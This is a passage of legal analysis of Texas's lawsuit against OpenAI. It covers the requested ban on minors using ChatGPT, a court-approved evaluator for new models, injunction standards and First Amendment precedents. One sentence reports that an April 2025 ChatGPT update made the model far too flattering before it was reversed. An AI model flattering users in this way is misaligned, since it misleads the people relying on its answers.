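Texas courts allow a Rule 91a motion based on Section 230 if the petition itself contains the necessary facts. In *In re Facebook* (2021), three women sued Facebook because traffickers had used its services to contact them when they were minors. The trial judge refused to dismiss the case, and Facebook went to the Texas Supreme Court before any trial. The court ordered the negligence and product liability claims dismissed but let the women continue under a state trafficking statute, because they alleged that Facebook had done more than fail to block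 other people's messages. If OpenAI lost its motion, it could seek the same early review, though Texas would have an easier reply than the women did because it is suing largely over OpenAI's own words.

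## The court orders Texas wants and how OpenAI can oppose them

Texas wants a judge to stop OpenAI from providing ChatGPT to minors in the state, and from releasing new AI models there until an outside evaluator approves them. It has asked for temporary as well as permanent injunctions, so the orders could take effect long before a trial. The state can get an injunction more easily than a private plaintiff. But both requests go well beyond what the DTPA and the SCOPE Act require, and OpenAI has good arguments against each.

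### The two requests

News reports do not mention an exception to the ban for teenagers whose parents agree. Texas also wants adequate age verification, according to Radar Digital, and the ban would be hard to enforce without it.

Bot Mutiny quotes the petition as calling for an evaluator "approved by the Court". Klibanoff describes the evaluator as court-appointed, which could mean something different. A judge who only approves the evaluator might choose from names that OpenAI and Texas propose.

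Texas asked for less in its case against Snap in the same county. It sought a permanent injunction that could require Snapchat to change how it markets and rates its app, disclose features the state calls addictive and improve its checks on parents, according to FOX 4's *Texas sues Snapchat alleging addictive design and child safety violations*. OpenAI could cite that request to argue that milder orders would address similar complaints.

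There is no report that Texas has asked for a hearing on a temporary injunction against OpenAI. Paxton has moved quickly in other cases. In August 2025 he sued the former congressman Beto O'Rourke, and within days a judge granted a temporary restraining order, which is a short emergency order. In a later petition, the State of Texas (2025) accused O'Rourke of misleadingly raising money for Democratic legislators who had left the state during a special session. If Texas has let weeks pass without seeking a hearing against OpenAI, the company can argue that the state does not see an emergency.

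### The usual test for a temporary injunction

In *Butnaru v. Ford Motor* (2002), the Texas Supreme Court said that a plaintiff who wants a temporary injunction must show:

- a valid legal claim against the defendant;
- a probable right to the relief it seeks;
- a probable, imminent and irreparable injury before the trial.

To show a probable right to relief, a plaintiff needs some evidence but doesn't have to prove that it will win. An injury is irreparable if money could not adequately make up for it. A teenager's death would clearly qualify, but the money a parent spent on a subscription because of a misleading advertisement usually would not, because it could be refunded.

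A temporary injunction is meant to preserve the status quo, the last peaceful state of affairs before the dispute. OpenAI could argue that teenagers were using ChatGPT for years before Texas sued, so a ban would change the status quo. Texas could reply that courts do not preserve illegal conduct, but it would first need evidence that OpenAI was probably breaking the law.

### How the test changes for the state

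Texas does not always have to meet the full test. In *State v. Texas Pet Foods* (1979), the state had sued the owner of a rendering plant over air and water pollution. The Texas Supreme Court held that when a statute authorises an injunction, a judge need not weigh the harm to the defendant against the benefit to the public. It also held that a defendant's promise to stop does not prevent an injunction.

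In *State v. Hollins* (2020), the clerk of Harris County planned to send applications for postal ballots to all of the county's roughly two million registered voters. The court held that the state could meet the irreparable-injury requirement by showing that the clerk was probably exceeding his powers. It reasoned that the state is harmed when local officials disregard its laws.

The DTPA authorises injunctions, so Texas can argue that it only has to show a probable violation. Texas also does not have to post a bond, the security a private plaintiff provides in case the injunction turns out to have been wrongly granted.

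OpenAI could answer that *Hollins* was about a public official and that the court in *Texas Pet Foods* was reviewing an order made after a trial. This might persuade a judge to ask for some evidence of urgency, but Texas appeals courts have often excused the state from proving irreparable injury when it enforces a statute. OpenAI would probably do better to argue that the orders Texas wants do not match the violations it alleges.

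For example, suppose the judge finds that the SCOPE Act covers ChatGPT and that OpenAI probably failed to verify parents. Those findings would justify an order to verify parents, but not a ban on all minors, which would include those whose parents OpenAI had properly verified.

### How specific an order must be

Under Rule 683 of the Texas Rules of Civil Procedure, an injunction must state its reasons and describe in reasonable detail what the defendant may not do. A temporary injunction must also set a date for trial. If an order omits the reasons or the trial date, a higher court can declare it void.

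The phrase "new AI model" could cause trouble because it is unclear whether it covers updates to an existing model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, found that the update made ChatGPT far too flattering, and reversed the change within days. If an update like that counts as a new model, the evaluator might have to approve the reversal too, which would leave Texans with the worse version for longer. If it does not count, OpenAI could change how ChatGPT treats vulnerable users without any review. Texas could solve part of the problem by exempting urgent safety fixes.

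### Appeals before trial

Either side can appeal a ruling on a temporary injunction immediately, normally by filing a notice within 20 days. The appeal would probably go to the Fifteenth Court of Appeals, which opened in September 2024. Before then, an appeal from Collin County would have gone to a court in Dallas whose justices are elected locally. Governor Greg Abbott appointed the Fifteenth Court's first three justices, and its seats first appeared on the statewide ballot in November 2026.

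OpenAI would have to obey the injunction during an appeal unless it persuaded the trial judge or the appeals court to put the order on hold. This makes the first hearing important, because the effects of losing teenage users or delaying a new model, even for a few weeks, would be hard to undo.

The Fifteenth Court would generally defer to the trial judge on disputed facts but would decide questions of law for itself. That suits OpenAI, whose main objections are about what the statutes and the Constitution allow. The losing side could then go to the Texas Supreme Court. An appeal over a temporary injunction would not prevent the trial from starting, unlike an appeal over Altman's special appearance.

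### The case for banning minors

Texas's best recent precedent on children and the internet is *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, in which the US Supreme Court upheld the state's age verification law for pornographic websites by six votes to three. The Court held that a state may keep minors from material that is obscene for them, and that adults have no right to see such material without proving their age.

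The Court applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a law must serve an important public interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. The websites had wanted strict scrutiny, under which the state must use the least restrictive means of achieving a compelling aim. Texas could argue that a ban on minors using ChatGPT deserves the same treatment as the age verification law, because adults could still use it after a quick check and protecting children from encouragement to self-harm is at least as important as keeping them from pornography.

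The decision supports age checks much better than it supports the ban. Minors have no constitutional right to pornography, so the Texas law took away none of their rights. But most of what a teenager gets from ChatGPT, such as an explanation of photosynthesis or help with a French essay, is lawful at any age.

### OpenAI's case for minors' access

OpenAI would probably rely on *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors. The Court said that a state can protect children from harm but has no general power to decide which ideas they may encounter. OpenAI could also cite *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), in which the Court overturned a law barring registered sex offenders from social media. The company could argue that if a state cannot cut convicted adults off from so much lawful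 speech, it should not cut off every 17-year-old either.

TikTok is making a similar argument in a Florida state court, where the state is suing it under a 2024 law called HB 3. The law bars children under 14 from social media platforms with addictive features and requires parental consent at 14 and 15. Waagmeester (2026) reported in *TikTok wants state's suit dismissed* that the company argues the law reduces its audience and silences the minors it is supposed to protect. The company also says the law does not explain how to obtain parental consent.

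OpenAI could adapt the point about audiences, but it would need to show that ChatGPT's answers are speech, or at least that teenagers have a right to receive them. Courts have not settled either question. OpenAI's figure for how many teenagers use ChatGPT for practical purposes would be more useful here than in its reply to the eight states, because it gives some idea of how much lawful use a ban would stop.

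Texas law gives OpenAI an argument that does not depend on the Constitution. The SCOPE Act requires companies to handle minors' accounts in certain ways and to give parents certain tools. Those duties imply that minors will use the services the Act covers, so it would be odd for a judge to enforce them by removing the minors. In 2025 the Texas House passed a bill to bar minors from having social media accounts, but it died in the Senate. OpenAI could argue that Paxton was asking a judge for a ban that legislators had not adopted even for social media.

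OpenAI could also invoke parents' rights. In November 2025, Texas voters added a parent's right to make decisions about a child's upbringing to the state constitution. A ban without an exception for parental consent would override a mother who wanted her son to use ChatGPT for algebra. Texas could reply that OpenAI does not know whether she is his mother, but the court could address that by ordering better verification instead of a ban.

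### What happened to Florida's request against Snapchat

In August 2025, Judge Mark Walker refused to make Snapchat comply with Florida's HB 3, a decision that looked like a good precedent for OpenAI until October 2026. According to Bloomberg Government, he had found in a related case that young people have free speech rights even without their parents' consent and that Florida could address addictive features in less burdensome ways.

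Walker had also blocked the law itself in that related case, which two technology trade groups brought. Florida appealed to the 11th Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers the state. In November 2025 a panel let the law take effect during the appeal, by a vote of two to one (Calvert, 2026, *Restricting Minors' Access to Social Media*). The court stressed that HB 3 targets particular functions that Florida considers addictive for young minors (11th Circuit, 2025).

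On 14 October 2026 a panel ruled unanimously for Florida. It found that HB 3 does not regulate what platforms publish and applies "wholly without regard to the topics discussed", according to The Straits Times' *Florida can enforce state law barring young kids from social media* (2026). In a second ruling that day, the court set aside Walker's decision in the Snap case and sent the case to state court. Florida did not get its injunction against Snap, but it can now ask a state judge for one.

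The rulings would not bind a Texas court, but they show that judges may accept restrictions on minors' access to a popular service. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, has also let Mississippi enforce a law on minors' social media accounts while a challenge continues. Mississippi argued in its *Response to Application* (2025) that the law should face intermediate scrutiny at most. The US Supreme Court let the law stay in force in August 2025, although Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that it was probably unconstitutional.

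OpenAI can still point to large differences between HB 3 and what Texas wants:

| | Florida's HB 3 | The ban Texas wants |
|---|---|---|
| Source | A statute that bars younger children | A judge's order under statutes that do not mention a ban |
| Ages | Under 14, with parental consent at 14 and 15 | All minors |
| Reason | Features such as autoplay and endless scrolling | Unsafe answers as well as features that encourage heavy use |

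The last difference may matter most. The 11th Circuit upheld HB 3 because Florida was not objecting to what people said on the platforms. Texas objects to much of ChatGPT's output, including advice about drugs and expressions of sympathy. That makes the ban look more like a content restriction, which courts usually review under strict scrutiny. Texas would have a better chance with an order limited to features that encourage compulsive use.

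A day later, the 11th Circuit also rejected a challenge to a Georgia law that requires parental consent for social media users under 16. The trade group NetChoice had challenged the whole law without giving the court enough evidence about all the services it covered, according to Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law* (2026). OpenAI could avoid that problem by contesting only the order against itself. It would still need to produce evidence about how teenagers in Texas use ChatGPT, which the state could then examine.

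A closer comparison may come from Florida's pending request for a temporary injunction against OpenAI itself.

### Whether the evaluator would be a prior restraint

A prior restraint is an official order that stops speech before a court has found it unlawful. US courts almost always reject such orders. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a cinema owner showed a film without first submitting it to the state's censors. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the censors had no firm deadline and he would have had to go to court to challenge a refusal. OpenAI could argue that an evaluator who could hold back a model would be much like the censors.

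OpenAI could also cite *Kinney v. Barnes* (2014), because Texas is asking the court to restrict models that do not yet exist. In that case, the Texas Supreme Court held that a judge may order someone to delete statements already found defamatory but may not forbid them to make similar statements in the future.

Texas would reply that a model is a product and that the evaluator would inspect its safeguards, much as regulators review a new drug before doctors can prescribe it. Texas could add that the Supreme Court has suggested the rule against prior restraints may not fully apply to advertising.

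The comparison with drugs has two weaknesses. Congress created the drug approval system by statute and set a standard for approval, while no Texas statute creates such a system for AI models. And an evaluator could hardly judge safeguards against harmful advice without judging the content of the model's output. OpenAI's objection would be particularly strong against a temporary order, because no court would yet have found that any of its models violated the law. But if courts decide that a chatbot's output is not speech, most of this argument fails.

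### Whether the order fits the deception

OpenAI could also oppose the evaluator on grounds other than free speech. The DTPA lets a judge issue injunctions "to restrain and prevent violations" of the Act, and the first count alleges deception. The obvious remedy is to order OpenAI to stop making the misleading statements or correct them. If OpenAI told every user that no outsider had reviewed a new model, the model might be unsafe, but OpenAI would not be lying about the review.

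Even the attorney general's broad interpretation of the Act seems to support OpenAI here. Under that interpretation, Bracewell and Syed explain, the state can compare anything a technology company publishes with what the company does. A company can fix a mismatch by changing its statements or its conduct. The evaluator would remove the first option, because OpenAI would need approval even if it made no claims about safety.

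Texas could argue that OpenAI presents each new model as safe, so the deception is likely to recur with each release, and that parents cannot check the claim themselves. Courts sometimes restrict lawful conduct to stop someone from repeating an offence, but Texas would have to explain why a narrower order would fail. For example, a judge could let OpenAI release models freely but forbid it to advertise one as safe for teenagers without supporting test results.

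### Who would judge, and by what standard

News reports on the petition do not say what a model would have to do to pass, so an evaluator might reject a model that gave one dangerous answer in a million conversations, or approve one that gave a hundred in the same number. They also do not mention a deadline for the decision, a way to challenge it or who would pay.

In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), the 11th Circuit threw out a Federal Trade Commission order that required a medical laboratory to adopt a reasonable data security programme after a file of patient information leaked. The court rejected the order because it did not specify what counted as reasonable, so no judge could fairly decide whether the company had obeyed. A Texas court would not have to follow the decision, but Rule 683 requires similar precision.

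OpenAI could add that deciding what the law requires is the judge's job. Texas courts can appoint outside experts, called masters, in exceptional cases, but the judge normally makes the final decision.

Texas could meet several of these objections by revising its request. It could propose a 30-day deadline and let OpenAI appeal any refusal to the judge. For a standard, it could use the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI risk management framework, which the Texas AI law already recognises as the basis for a defence. But the framework mostly describes how a company should find and manage risks, so the evaluator would still need a pass mark.

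### Effects outside Texas

OpenAI usually releases a model nationwide at once. If it had to wait for approval in Texas, it could delay the release everywhere or leave Texans with the older model. OpenAI could argue that a county judge would then influence what people in Ohio can use, and that the Constitution limits a state's power over business in other states.

Texas has a good reply in *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the pork eaten there came from farms in other states. The Supreme Court upheld the law and rejected the idea that a state may never regulate in a way that affects business elsewhere. The order Texas wants covers only users in Texas, and any national delay would be OpenAI's choice.

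Separating Texans from other users is also possible. Pornhub blocked visitors from Texas in 2024 because of the state's age verification law. Separating them would be harder for OpenAI because it also supplies models to companies that build them into their own products. A hospital group with offices in Houston and Denver might have to run two versions of the same software. A judge might consider that burden in drafting the order, but it is probably the weakest of OpenAI's four objections.

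### OpenAI's own outside assessors

OpenAI already lets outsiders test its models. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), it said that the US and UK governments' AI safety institutes and independent groups such as METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs had helped it check for important risks. It reported their findings "where possible and relevant", which gave it considerable control over what the public learned.

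In mid-November 2026, about three weeks after Texas sued, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire had agreed to examine the company from within as embedded assessors.

| | Embedded assessors | The evaluator Texas wants |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Agreement with OpenAI | Court approval |
| Subject | A scope agreed with OpenAI | The safeguards of each new model for Texas users |
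| Publication | Independent, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays | No terms reported |
| Power to block a release | None reported | Yes, in Texas |

OpenAI could use these agreements to argue that a court-approved evaluator is unnecessary. Texas would answer that an assessor who cannot stop a release offers less protection, and that OpenAI could end a voluntary arrangement. Under *Texas Pet Foods*, the company's new precautions would not by themselves prevent an injunction. METR and Apollo are also better known for testing whether AI systems can act dangerously on their own than for studying how chatbots affect teenagers.

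The agreements may also help Texas by making it harder for OpenAI to say that outside review is impractical or would expose its secrets. They suggest a compromise, too. A judge could require OpenAI to give an assessor access before each release and to publish the findings on risks to minors, but leave the release decision to the company. Such an order would fit a case about deception much better than a power to block new models, because it would give parents information they now lack.
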